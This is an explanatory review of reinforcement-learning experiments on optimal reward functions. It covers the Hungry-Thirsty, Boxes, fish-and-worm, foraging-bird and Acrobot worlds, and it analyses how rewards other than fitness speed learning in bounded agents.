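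In the constant condition, the best reward favours opening boxes more strongly, giving 0.1 or 0.2 for the step on which a box is half-open. Food follows at once in this condition, and the agent gets more reward for eating it than for opening the box. The balance between opening and eating matters, because in the step condition some rewards kept both boxes open more often than the best reward did, but only because the agent didn't take the time to eat.

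In both conditions, the best reward also gives more for a meal when the other box is still open. To get that larger amount, the agent has to open one box, hurry to the other and eat there before the first one closes. With this reward, the agent learns to run back and forth between the boxes. Under the fitness-based reward, it mostly waits near one box until the box closes, then opens it again.

### Whether running between the boxes is worth it

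Singh and colleagues argue that running between the boxes gives higher fitness in most environments, because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the average walk to the other box is shorter. Dabney and Barto conclude instead that the best policy is to camp at one box, because the box beside the agent will probably close before the agent could reach the other one. They average the probability of this over the possible distances and get 0.684. With the distances they list, their formula actually gives 0.57, which is still more than one half.

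Neither calculation gives the number of meals per step, which is what determines fitness. Assume that moves never fail and the agent makes no random moves. A camping agent needs one step to open the box, one to eat and, on average, ten for the box to close, so it eats every 12 steps. A running agent needs two steps at the box, the walk to the other box, and some waiting if that box is still open when it arrives. Using Dabney and Barto's distances, this works out as follows:

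| Distance between boxes | Share of environments | Steps per meal when camping | Steps per meal when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 1/6 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 12 | 12.9 |
| 15 | 1/6 | 12 | 17.3 |

Running is better in half of the environments and camping in the other half. Averaged over all of them, an agent that always ran would eat about 3 per cent more than one that always camped, but failed moves make every walk longer and could easily reverse that difference. Running between the boxes is the agent's most striking behaviour under the best reward, but learning sooner to open boxes at all is more likely to be the main reason for its higher fitness.

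### How much the starting values explain

The simple fitness-based reward did very badly in Hungry-Thirsty, and in Boxes the best reward beat it by a large margin. Much of that gap may come from how the agent's value table was initialized rather than from anything specific to water or boxes. The simple reward is never negative, so starting the value table at zero is not optimistic and does not encourage exploration. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Keeping the simple reward and starting the table at high values would test it directly.

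The general fitness-based reward controls for the effect. It lets the designer choose the reward for a hungry step, and in both Boxes conditions the best choice was slightly negative. The agent then explores optimistically but has no incentive to drink or open boxes except when those actions lead to food. When the best reward overall still produces more fitness, the extra fitness must come from how it distinguishes between hungry states or between meals. This comparison supports the claim that rewarding something other than fitness helps, but the much larger gap between the best reward and the simple reward shouldn't count as evidence for it.

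Dabney and Barto's results suggest that the remaining gap can be modest. They tested rewards with a different learner, SARSA, which also keeps a table but bases its estimates on the actions it is likely to take instead of the best available ones. In 30 sampled Boxes environments, a simple reward they wrote by hand from the fitness function earned a total fitness of 11,847, while the reward from the 2009 search earned 13,374, or 13 per cent more. They say they had not yet tried a world in which a handmade reward would do badly. The 2009 search had also tuned its reward for a Q-learning agent, so the gap might have been larger if they had searched for a new reward to suit SARSA.

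### What the reward contains and what the agent learns

Singh and colleagues claim that the reward found by the search captures what is the same in every environment, and that the values the agent learns during its life capture what is particular to the environment it is in. In Hungry-Thirsty, thirst always prevents eating, so a penalty for thirst is useful in any life. The location of the water changes from life to life, so the agent has to learn it. In Boxes, food always comes from opening a box, and the agent has to learn where the boxes are.

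The researchers show the policy of one Hungry-Thirsty agent as arrows on the map. In the two rooms that contain food and water, almost all the arrows lead to the water when the agent is thirsty and to the food when it isn't. In the other two rooms the policy is mostly random, because the agent rarely goes there once it has settled into its route. An agent that inherited this policy in a world with the food in a different corner would walk to the wrong place, but the four reward values would still be as useful to it as before.

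The small negative values in the best rewards suit the agent, which is also the same in every life. They encourage exploration only because the agent's table starts near zero. If the table started at −10, any action the agent had tried would have a higher value than the untried ones, and the agent would need different reward values.

These experiments could hardly have contradicted the claim, though, because the reward could not depend on position, so the search could not encode the food's location in it. Niekum's experiment is a better test because he also ran a version in which the reward could use the agent's coordinates. The best reward in that version gave only slightly higher fitness than the one that used hunger and thirst alone, which is roughly what the claim predicts. The small gain is also compatible with the claim, because the walls never move and food and water are always in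 corners. Adding inputs that were pure noise slowed the search only a little.

Dabney and Barto's result fits the claim less well. They improved a reward step by step, calculating how a small change in each of its values would affect fitness over a life. In Boxes, the resulting reward scored 13,833, slightly more than the reward from the 2009 search, by helping the agent learn very quickly in some environments while leaving it unable to learn in others. They explain that the method was maximising total fitness, and fast learning in some environments outweighed the loss elsewhere. So the reward with the highest average fitness may suit the common or easy environments and fail in the rest, rather than capture what all the environments share.

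*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* names three kinds of problem in which searching over rewards should be especially useful: those with many possible environments, those whose environment changes over time, and those in which the agent's life is short. Both grid worlds have many possible environments, and the step condition of Boxes adds a change halfway through life. Singh and colleagues say that lives in Boxes are generally too short for the agent to reach an optimal policy. The step condition therefore has all three features, and in it the fitness-based reward leaves the agent with nothing to learn for 10,000 steps.

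Sutton and Barto's standard reinforcement learning textbook advises designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A reward for drinking, when the designer cares only about eating, tells the agent something about how. Singh and colleagues still think the advice is sound for people who write rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect a reward for a subgoal without ever reaching the goal. Their own rewards avoided this problem because their search rejected every candidate that led the agent to drink or open boxes instead of eating.

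### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Singh and colleagues also wanted the experiments to show that a single search for high fitness could produce both extrinsic and intrinsic motivation. Psychologists call a person or animal extrinsically motivated when it acts to get a particular outcome, such as food or money, and intrinsically motivated when it acts because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, who watched rhesus monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward for solving them.

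For these learners in these worlds, rewards that depended on thirst or the state of the boxes as well as on eating led to more eating than rewards that depended on eating alone. Singh and colleagues interpret the agent's behaviour in the first half of the step condition as playing with the boxes, and say that psychologists would regard it as intrinsically motivated. However, the agent is a table of numbers that are slightly higher for some actions than for others, and the experiment doesn't measure interest or enjoyment. The behaviour resembles play in that the agent handles objects repeatedly with no immediate benefit, and benefits later from what it has learned.

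The rewards for water and for opening boxes have the same values. In Hungry-Thirsty, a hungry agent gets −0.01 when it isn't thirsty and −0.05 when it is. In the step condition of Boxes, a hungry agent gets −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Drinking and opening a box have no fitness value of their own, but both make eating possible. The 2009 paper presents the reward for water as extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes as intrinsic, but the difference is that people think of thirst as a bodily need and of opening boxes as curiosity.

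By 2010, Singh and colleagues had concluded that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. They place rewards on a continuum according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success. Sex is closer to the direct end than childhood play, but even sex only makes descendants more likely. They write that, strictly speaking, one could call every primary reward intrinsic, because none rewards evolutionary success itself. According to Barto and colleagues, a reward's place on the continuum also depends on how complex the connection with success is.

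On this view, it doesn't matter whether a reward comes from inside or outside the agent. Even the pleasure Harlow's monkeys took in the puzzles depended partly on the puzzles. Singh and colleagues do suggest why curiosity and novelty, the usual examples of intrinsic motivation, depend so much on an animal's internal state. Members of a species live in different places but have similar bodies and brains, so an evolved reward can rely on internal signals wherever they live. In the researchers' later experiment with the worm-hunting bird, the best reward depended on how recently the bird had tried each action, which is information from its own memory.

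Other researchers still define intrinsic reward by what the reward depends on. According to *VendiRL* (2025), intrinsic rewards evaluate variables internal to the agent, which is why they work in many environments. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for a reward that the agent can compute using only what it observes during its life. By the first definition, the part of the Boxes reward that depends on hunger is intrinsic and the part that depends on the boxes is not, which is the reverse of how Singh and colleagues label them. By the second, the whole reward is intrinsic, because the agent observes both. These definitions may be more useful than the continuum to a designer who wants to know whether a reward will work in a new environment, since they concern what the agent must be able to sense. The continuum is about why a reward exists, and placing a reward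 on it requires knowing the fitness function.

Homeostatic theories offer another explanation of reward, deriving it from the body's need to keep quantities such as water and energy within safe limits. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls this a more grounded account, but points out that such theories still rely on evolution to explain the limits and the drives. The Hungry-Thirsty result helps show why. A penalty for thirst looks like a homeostatic drive, but the need for water alone doesn't determine how strong the drive should be. The best strength was the one that led to the most eating, and stronger drives than that kept the agent better watered but less fit.

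In the 2009 experiments, the researchers chose the fitness function and tried the rewards one by one. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to natural evolution. Agents that keep their energy up live longer and have more children, and each child inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations. Starting from random rewards, the population evolved positive rewards for food, as expected. The rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. A negative reward makes sense because movement uses energy, but the positive one surprised the 2024 researchers because it can make agents too active to forage efficiently. The same evolutionary process produced both, so it is risky to infer from an evolved reward alone what was useful in the environments where it evolved.

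## Fish or bait: how the best reward changes with the length of life

In the Boxes experiment, agents lived for either 10,000 or 20,000 steps, but the longer lives also had a different food supply, so the results don't isolate the effect of lifetime on the best reward. To isolate it, Sorg kept the world and the agent the same and searched for the best reward for every lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000. For some lifetimes, the best reward he found punished the agent for getting the food that the designer valued most.

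### A world with two foods

The world is a 6 by 6 grid with some internal walls. The top right corner never runs out of worms, and the bottom right corner never runs out of fish. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm or eat. In the worm corner, it can eat a worm on the spot or pick one up as bait. To get a fish, it has to carry a worm to the fish corner and eat there. If it eats on the way, it eats the worm.

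The agent is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished the rest of the time. Each worm adds 0.04 to fitness and each fish adds 1, so one fish is worth 25 worms.

The agent observes its position, its hunger level and whether it is carrying a worm, so its environment is a Markov decision process. It uses tabular Q-learning with all values initially zero, a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate ε of 0.1.

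Given enough time, this agent would learn to fish from the fitness-based reward. The two corners are at least five moves apart, so a cycle of picking up a worm, walking to the fish, eating and walking back takes at least 12 steps. At that pace, fishing forever has a discounted return of about 8.3, counted from when the agent picks up a worm. Eating a worm on every step has a discounted return of 4.

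Fishing is much harder to learn, though. The agent can live on worms by finding one corner and continuing to eat there, but to fish it has to pick up a worm, which earns it no fitness, and carry it across the grid without eating it. An agent that chose among its six actions at random would have only about a 3 per cent chance of keeping a worm for 20 steps.

The reward can depend only on the agent's hunger level, so three numbers define it, one for each level. Sorg tried 39 values for each number, for 59,319 combinations in total. The values were 0, the numbers from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, the numbers from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the negatives of all of these. He settled on this grid after several rounds of the experiment.

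### Three ranges of lifetime

The best reward changed twice as the lifetime grew:

| Lifetime in steps | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish | Where the fitness comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Small and positive | Zero | Almost all from worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Large and positive | Large and negative | Almost all from worms |
| 26,000 and above | Large and negative | Large and positive | Almost all from fish |

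The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In a shorter life, rewarding fish is pointless because the agent will hardly ever catch one. Many other values would probably have worked as well as the zero in the first row.

With lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it. Sorg explains the negative reward for fish as a way to keep the agent eating worms. An agent that happens to catch a fish and gets a large reward for it may start carrying worms across the grid when it would do better to stay put and eat them.

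When the agent lives for 26,000 steps or more, the signs in the best reward reverse. The designer still counts every worm eaten as a small gain, but the best reward now punishes the agent for eating one. The agent cannot use a worm as bait once it has eaten it, and a habit of eating worms delays learning to fish.

The agent has no information about how long it will live. It doesn't observe the time, and its discount factor is the same for every lifetime. Two agents with the same reward behave alike for their first 10,000 steps, apart from chance, even if one will live for 10,000 steps and the other for 50,000. The lifetime affects behaviour only through the reward the designer picks, so the designer has to search for the best reward again when the lifetime changes. Later work gives the learning algorithm the length of the lifetime. The learned training objectives in *Discovering Temporally-Aware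 Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) shift from optimism to pessimism over the agent's lifetime, and they also worked for training lengths that the researchers had not used when learning them.

### Why a late switch to fishing doesn't pay

A fish provides 25 times as much fitness as a worm, but an agent that fishes gains fitness only about twice as fast as one that eats worms. The worm-eating agent gains up to 0.04 per step, while the fishing agent gains 1 every 12 steps at best, or 0.083 per step.

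During the 12,000 steps it takes to learn to fish, the agent gives up about 12,000 × 0.04 = 480 units of fitness it could have got from worms. Once it can fish, it gains at most 0.043 more per step than a worm-eater, so it needs at least another 11,000 steps to catch up. In a life much shorter than 23,000 steps, an agent that learns to fish therefore ends up with less total fitness than one that eats worms.

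Sorg found the switch at 26,000 steps. That leaves 14,000 steps to make up the 480 units, which implies a gain of about 0.034 per step over eating worms, or one fish every 13.5 steps. This is a plausible pace for an agent that makes one random choice in ten. Assuming that the worm-eater gains 0.04 from the first step, and that the fishing agent gains nothing for 12,000 steps and then one fish every 13.5, their fitness at different lifetimes would be roughly:

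| Lifetime in steps | Eating worms throughout | Learning to fish |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 600 | 220 |
| 20,000 | 800 | 590 |
| 26,000 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | 1,330 |
| 40,000 | 1,600 | 2,070 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,810 |

More generally, if an agent takes L steps to learn to fish and then gains f per step, against b per step from worms, fishing breaks even at a lifetime of

$$T = \frac{f}{f-b}\,L$$

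With these numbers, f/(f − b) is about 2.2, so every extra thousand steps of learning raises the break-even lifetime by about 2,200 steps.

The result also depends on the designer counting fitness from the first step. If the first 12,000 steps were an uncounted training period, the agent would lose no fitness by learning to fish, and fishing would be better as soon as it had learned. Sorg describes an earlier reward, by Şimşek and Barto, that is given for changes in the agent's own value estimates. The agent explores well with this reward if it has an initial period without evaluation.

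### The best reward that keeps the designer's ranking

The fitness-based reward is 1 for a fish, 0.04 for a worm and 0 for a famished step. Adding a constant to every reward can change how a Q-learning agent explores, so comparing the best reward with these exact values would have been unfair. Sorg therefore added a constant c to all three values, chose the best c between −1 and 1 for each lifetime, and compared the best reward with the result.

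With the best constant, the agent still switched to fishing, but only at a lifetime of about 40,000 steps. At lifetimes below 26,000 steps, where both agents lived on worms, the overall best reward did only slightly better. Its advantage grew between 26,000 and 40,000 steps, where only its agent fished, and then stayed at about 450 units.

The break-even formula accounts for both figures. If the two agents fish at the same pace once they have learned, a switch at 40,000 steps implies a learning time of about 18,500 steps, which is 6,500 more than with the overall best reward. At one fish every 13.5 steps, those 6,500 steps are worth about 480 units. The difference stays constant because learning late loses an agent no more than those 480 units, even in a longer life.

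The first few entries in the agent's table may explain why it learns late. Suppose the agent carries a worm into a square it hasn't visited before and eats it there. With no constant, the entry for eating in that square rises from 0 to 0.004. This is now the square's highest entry, so the agent will probably eat its worm there next time too. If c is −0.05, eating the worm earns −0.01 and the entry falls to −0.001, so the agent tries other actions first. But those earn −0.05 each, and their entries fall to −0.005. Once the agent has tried them all, eating the worm has the highest entry again.

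No constant can remove this incentive, because eating a worm always earns 0.04 more than a famished step, but a search over all three numbers can find rewards that do. If eating a worm earns −1, eating one lowers the entry to −0.1, and the agent will try the other actions many times before it eats another worm in that square.

A constant can still determine which food the agent settles for. For lifetimes of up to about 40,000 steps, the best constant leaves the reward for a worm slightly above zero. For longer lifetimes, it makes that reward slightly negative. Sorg calls this change crucial because the sign of the reward affects how the agent explores early in its life.

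The control therefore rules out the explanation that the best reward wins only because it makes the agent's starting values more or less optimistic. It also rules out more than Sorg claims. He notes that many other rewards rank histories as the designer does, which is true of rewards in general. But a reward made of only these three numbers can keep the designer's ranking only if it treats 25 worms as equal to one fish. That fixes the numbers up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, and the multiplier makes no difference to a Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero. So the control covers every reward of this form that keeps the designer's ranking, except those with very large constants.

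### More random exploration, a later switch

Sorg also repeated the search with different exploration rates. The more often the agent acted at random, the longer its life had to be before the best reward favoured fish.

Random actions harm an agent carrying a worm. One random action in six is to eat, so even an agent that has learned the way will eat its worm by accident with probability ε/6 on each step. Over a five-step walk, it will eat about 8 per cent of its worms by accident when ε is 0.1 and 35 per cent when ε is 0.5. Random moves also make the walk longer. An agent eating in the worm corner loses only a step or two to a random action before it eats again.

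A high exploration rate therefore makes fishing slower to learn and, because ε stays the same for the agent's whole life, less productive afterwards. The lower productivity can have a large effect by itself. If the pace of fishing fell from 0.074 to 0.06 per step, with the learning time and the return from worms unchanged, the break-even lifetime would rise from 26,000 to 36,000 steps.

So for a life slightly longer than 26,000 steps, increasing ε can change the best reward function from one that rewards fish to one that rewards worms, even though the world, the lifetime and the designer's preferences stay the same.

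### How strong the evidence for the reversal is

Sorg concludes that an optimal reward need not preserve the designer's preferences. This is clearest in the middle range of lifetimes, where the designer prefers fish to worms but the best reward gives more for worms than for fish. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would never catch a fish, however long it lived. If it lived for 50,000 steps instead of 25,000, it would end with roughly 2,000 units, when it could have had about 2,800 by fishing.

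But the reversal also matters least in this range. The best fitness-based reward gives more for fish than for worms, yet it yields almost the same fitness, since its agent also lives on worms. The reward for a fish has little effect on an agent that rarely catches one. Sorg reports that the best reward was ahead at every lifetime, but he gives no significance test for these small differences, and the highest of 59,319 noisy estimates will tend to look better than it is. However, he ran a separate experiment for each lifetime and describes a heavy penalty for fish across the whole range. If the reward for fish had no effect, its sign should have varied from one lifetime to the next. The penalty probably helps a little, although its exact size may mean nothing.

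The longer lives provide better evidence. There the best reward ranks a fish above a worm, as the designer does, but it makes eating a worm worse than eating nothing, whereas the designer counts a worm as a gain. (Sorg does not report the reward for a famished step, but he explains that the penalty keeps the agent from being distracted by worms, which only works if a famished step has a higher reward than a worm.) In this range, giving up the designer's ranking gains about 450 units, too much to attribute to a lucky estimate. This result holds even if the search missed the true optimum.

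The size of the advantage may depend on how the comparison was set up. Sorg used the same learning rate and exploration rate for every reward in the main search, whereas Singh and colleagues scored each reward at its best settings. A lower exploration rate might have helped the fitness-based agent learn to fish sooner. The rewards also could not depend on whether the agent was carrying a worm. A small bonus for carrying one towards the fish might have taught the agent to fish without any penalty for eating worms, and perhaps faster. The experiment shows that the best reward based on hunger alone can contradict the designer's preferences in this world, but a designer who could use more signals might not need such a reward.

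The search also takes a lot of computation, a problem Sorg leaves for future work. Trying all 59,319 rewards once each, in lives of 40,000 steps, takes about 2.4 billion steps, and each reward needs many lives for a reliable average. With the reward the search finds, each agent learns to fish about 6,500 steps sooner. More than 360,000 agents would have to use that reward before they saved as many steps as the search took, so such a search makes sense only if simulated steps use far fewer resources than real ones.

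## Foraging agents that plan or perceive too little

The agent in the fish-and-worm world was short of time, but other agents have limits that a longer life doesn't remove. They may look only a few steps ahead, be unable to see what they are looking for, or learn a model that cannot describe their world. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, built foraging agents with each of these limits and searched for a reward to suit each one. In all the foraging experiments, the designer wants the agent to eat as many worms per step as possible, over a run so long that the time spent learning hardly matters.

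### Looking a few steps ahead

The first experiment uses the worm-hunting bird and its counting-based planner, but the bird can now see where the worm is. The world is a 3 by 3 grid in which walls make each row a corridor with a dead end on the right. Each new worm appears in a different corridor from the last.

The longest trip from one worm to the next takes six moves. Eating is the seventh step, and the fitness-based reward comes on the eighth, when the bird is no longer hungry. A bird that plans eight steps ahead can therefore find the reward from any square. It takes six steps to reach and eat the next worm when that worm is in a neighbouring corridor, and seven when it must travel between the outer two, for an average of 0.158 worms per step.

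With a shorter horizon, the bird plans well only when it is near the worm. If no sequence of actions within its horizon ends in a meal, every action has a value of zero, so the bird picks actions at random and wanders until it happens to come within range.

Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird has not taken recently. If c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s, the reward is

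$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\varphi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here φ_F is 1 on the step after a meal and 0 otherwise, and the designer chooses the weights β_F and β_c. The term in brackets is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. It drops each time the bird takes the action and then grows back, so it never fades permanently. A bird too far from the worm to plan a meal now has a reason to prefer some moves over others, and it searches the grid instead of wandering.

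For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best weights in runs of 10,000 steps, then compared the resulting reward with the fitness-based reward in 200 runs of 200,000 steps. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so it acts at random whatever its reward. From depth 8 onwards, the fitness-based reward already produces the best possible behaviour. Between those depths the bonus helped a lot, and in some cases a bird with the bonus ate at least as much as a bird that had the fitness-based reward and planned two steps further ahead.

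How much computation it takes to look two steps further ahead depends on the planner. The bird has five actions, so a planner that examines every sequence of actions would have 25 times as many to examine. A planner that updates a table of all the states needs only two more rounds of updates. In a world this small, a designer could simply let the bird plan deeper.

Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other kinds of limit. An agent that can barely use its reward gains nothing from a better one, and they conjecture that an agent without limits doesn't need one. A better reward should therefore help most when an agent's limits fall between these extremes.

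### A worm the bird cannot see

In the second experiment, the bird can plan as far ahead as it needs to, but it perceives the worm only when it stands on the same square. The researchers compared four agents over 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Fitness-based reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
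| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13.4 |
| Belief-tracking agent | – | – | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

The belief-tracking agent remembers which dead ends it has checked since its last meal and plans accordingly. Its result is close to the best possible. From an outer corridor, the best plan is to check the middle one first, and the bird then reaches the worm in 6 steps if it is there and 11 if it isn't. From the middle corridor, the bird needs 6 or 12 steps. The average is 8⅔ steps per worm, or 0.1154 worms per step.

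The bird with the fitness-based reward eats about 1/700 as much as a bird that acts at random. At first it also moves at random, because its model contains no food. Eventually it finds and eats a worm, say at the end of the top corridor. The bird treats each observation as a complete state, so its model now records that stepping onto this square sometimes reveals a worm. After one success in n visits, the estimated chance is 1/n. Each failed visit lowers this estimate but never brings it to zero, while the model still contains no food in the other two corridors. The bird therefore keeps stepping off the square and back onto it. It finds nothing there, because the next worm is in another corridor and stays there until the bird eats it. A bird that moves at random will sooner or later enter that corridor.

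Singh and colleagues describe this as the model "hallucinating" food in places where the bird has eaten before. They report the same comparison over lives of 10,000 steps, in which the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms with the fitness-based reward, 60.5 with random actions and 408.7 with the best reward. The random bird's rate is the same in both sets of runs, as expected for an agent that doesn't learn. With the fitness-based reward, the rate over 200,000 steps amounts to 1.7 worms, so a life twenty times as long brought less than one extra worm. This is consistent with the bird getting stuck early and not recovering. The best reward produced 0.041 worms per step in the short runs and 0.0745 in the long ones. Neither paper explains the difference, but the bird may need thousands of steps to reach its highest eating rate.

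The best reward gives the bonus nearly seven times as much weight as eating because the bonus has to outweigh the food that the bird's model wrongly predicts. Suppose the bird has just left a dead end. Turning straight back would repeat an action it took two steps earlier, for a bonus of about 0.49. An action it last took twenty steps ago would earn about 0.94. The difference is about three times the 0.147 it would get for a meal, so the bird moves on. Singh and colleagues compare the result to a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying the next. The weight on eating still has to be positive, because otherwise the bird would eat worms only as a side effect of exploring.

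Potential-based shaping, which adds differences of a function of state to the reward, could not have solved this problem. Such additions leave the optimal policy unchanged, and the optimal policy in the bird's faulty model is to keep returning to the same square.

Some of the bonus's benefit comes from the memory it gives the bird, rather than from the change in goal. To compute the bonus, the bird must store when it last took each action in each state, and this record contains information about where it has already looked. A designer could instead put the memory into the agent's state, as in the belief-tracking agent, and get 0.1153 worms per step rather than 0.0745. That would be easy in this small world, but Sorg points out that there are often many more belief states than original states, so planning requires more computation.

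### A model that is wrong in one place

The next agent always sees the worm and plans without a depth limit, but its model relies on an assumption that fails in part of the world. In the Dark Room world, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners. The shortest route between them passes through a dark room two squares long, where the agent's location sensor gives the same reading on both squares. The agent observes no change when it moves between them, so its model gives it no reason to make that move. The model also predicts that an agent leaving the room will sometimes come out on the far side, so with the fitness-based reward, the agent keeps entering the room and leaving it on the side where it came in.

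In the Windy world, a fan stands on the short route and always blows away from the worm. When the agent tries to move from the fan's square, the wind overrides the move 95 per cent of the time and pushes the agent back. The agent's model assumes that its next location doesn't depend on where the worm is. The model therefore combines experiences with the worm on one side and on the other, and predicts that the wind will sometimes carry the agent towards the worm. With the fitness-based reward, the agent tries to push through, although walking around would be quicker.

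Sorg and colleagues gave this agent a reward with three weighted terms. The first is for eating, as before. The second measures how badly the model has recently predicted the result of a given action. The third is a bonus of roughly 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action, so it shrinks with experience.

The measure of model error has to distinguish a wrong model from randomness in the world. For each possible outcome of an action, the agent keeps a moving average of its prediction errors, then squares these averages to get the measure. Suppose a move succeeds nine times in ten and the model predicts exactly that. Each success gives an error of 0.1 and each failure an error of −0.9, so the errors average to zero over time. In the dark room, the errors come in runs, because an agent that entered at the top keeps coming out at the top while its model predicts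 that it will sometimes come out at the bottom. These runs move the average away from zero. The researchers made one ordinary move in ten fail in both worlds to check that the measure could distinguish the two cases.

The researchers found the best weights for each world separately. They then tried each reward in the other world, along with a rounded version of the two:

| Reward | Eating | Model error | Untried actions | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
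|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that takes the long way round | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Both tuned rewards penalise the agent heavily for actions whose results it predicts badly, so it learns to go around the trap. The small bonus for untried actions is there because every model predicts badly at first, and an agent with only the penalty might avoid places that it could have learned to predict.

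The reward tuned for the Windy world did as well in the Dark Room as the reward tuned for the Dark Room. The Dark Room reward reached 97 per cent of the best result in the Windy world, more than twice what the fitness-based reward achieved there. The two rewards work in both worlds because they depend on the agent's prediction errors, not on anything specific to darkness or wind.

Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration, and the two worlds are similar, each with one trap on the short route and a safe way around it. If the only way to the food led through a square the agent could not model, the same penalty might keep it from eating at all. The comparison with the best agent also makes the rewards look slightly better than they are in the Dark Room. An agent that tracked its own position could walk through the room and would probably eat more than 0.0903 worms per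 step, but the researchers did not build one.

### An arm that needs the same reward at every resolution

The researchers had designed all these worlds themselves, so they also tested Acrobot, a standard problem. A two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply torque only at the joint in the middle. The agent has to swing the tip more than one segment's length above the fixed joint. The designer wants it to do this fifty times in as few steps as possible, so its early attempts count too.

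The agent uses Q-learning. The arm's state consists of two angles and two speeds, all continuous, so a table cannot list every state. The agent divides the range of each variable into k intervals and estimates values from many overlapping grids. A small k lets the agent generalise from few attempts but makes its estimates cruder, so the best k isn't obvious. The reward can be any constant plus any multiple of the tip's height h, which runs from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5. The fitness-based reward is a constant −1 per step.

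At every resolution k the researchers tried, the best reward found was about −0.1 + h. It beat the fitness-based reward except at k = 2, where the agent's value estimates were too crude to make use of the height. For many starting values of k, improving the reward helped more than finding a better k.

The agent's architecture matters less here than in the foraging worlds, and a designer who changed the resolution could have kept the old reward. With the fitness-based reward, an agent at any resolution gets −1 on every step until it first succeeds by chance, so it needs earlier feedback on its progress, which a reward for height provides. The space of rewards was also small, since only the signs and the ratio of the two weights affect this learner.

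Even so, this reward would not suit every agent. It is positive whenever h is above 0.1, and the learner does not discount. An agent skilled enough to hold the tip just below the line would collect about 0.4 per step while it stayed there, and would have no reason to finish. The reward works because the Q-learning agent isn't skilled enough to do this.

### Paying for the search

All these comparisons leave out the computation needed to find the reward. Sorg concedes in his dissertation that he has shown a benefit only "if one ignores the expense of finding the solution". That computation could have been used for deeper planning, a better memory or a finer model.

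Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, tested whether searching for a reward is worth that computation. They use the term weak mitigation when some reward gives an agent higher fitness than the fitness-based reward does, however much it costs to find. Weak mitigation can still be useful in practice if the designer uses the reward for long enough to recover the cost. Strong mitigation requires the search to pay for itself within the agent's own budget. Let A(θ) be an ordinary agent with settings θ, such as its planning depth, and let C_A(θ) be the same agent with an added part that searches for a reward. For a resource limit τ, strong mitigation means that

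$$\max_{\theta:\ \mathrm{Res}(C_A(\theta))\,\le\,\tau} \mathbb{E}\big[F \mid C_A(\theta)\big] \;>\; \max_{\theta:\ \mathrm{Res}(A(\theta))\,\le\,\tau} \mathbb{E}\big[F \mid A(\theta)\big]$$

Res is the amount of the resource that an agent uses, which in the experiments is processor time per decision. The ordinary agent can spend all of its time on planning, but the other agent has to plan less deeply to leave time for its search.

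The agent now contains a second learner, the critic. At each step, the critic receives the fitness-based reward and chooses a reward function for the planner, or actor, which then chooses an action. Unlike the bird's weights, which stayed fixed for its whole life, this reward function changes as the agent gains experience.

The researchers tried several kinds of critic. Some treat the choice of reward function as a multi-armed bandit problem and learn which one works best. This is difficult because a reward function may take a while to show its effect, and what the actor does under one reward determines where it starts under the next. One of these critics, AtEase, therefore keeps each reward function in place for a while before evaluating it. Another critic adjusts the weights continuously, using a gradient method from *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010).

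The simplest test was a larger version of the corridor world. Each corridor has a supply of poor food worth 0.01 that never runs out, and one corridor also has good food worth 1, which moves to another corridor after the agent eats it. The critic could change the weights on a recency bonus, a bonus for rarely tried actions and the distance to the good food. AtEase chose among 125 combinations of these weights. When all the agents planned five steps ahead, those with a critic collected more than the ordinary agent. They collected less than an agent that had the best reward from the start, because they had to find that reward during their lives.

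That comparison ignores time. When Bratman and colleagues counted it, agents with a critic did better at tight limits, and the ordinary agent did better once it had enough time to plan well:

| World | Planner and model | When the agent with a critic did better |
|---|---|---|
| Small corridor world | Looks 3 to 11 steps ahead | Below about 0.22 ms per decision |
| Larger corridor world with pits | Tree search, correct model given | Below about 8 ms |
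| The same with dark rooms | Tree search, faulty model given | Below about 2 ms |
| Both larger worlds | Tree search, model learned | At every setting tested |
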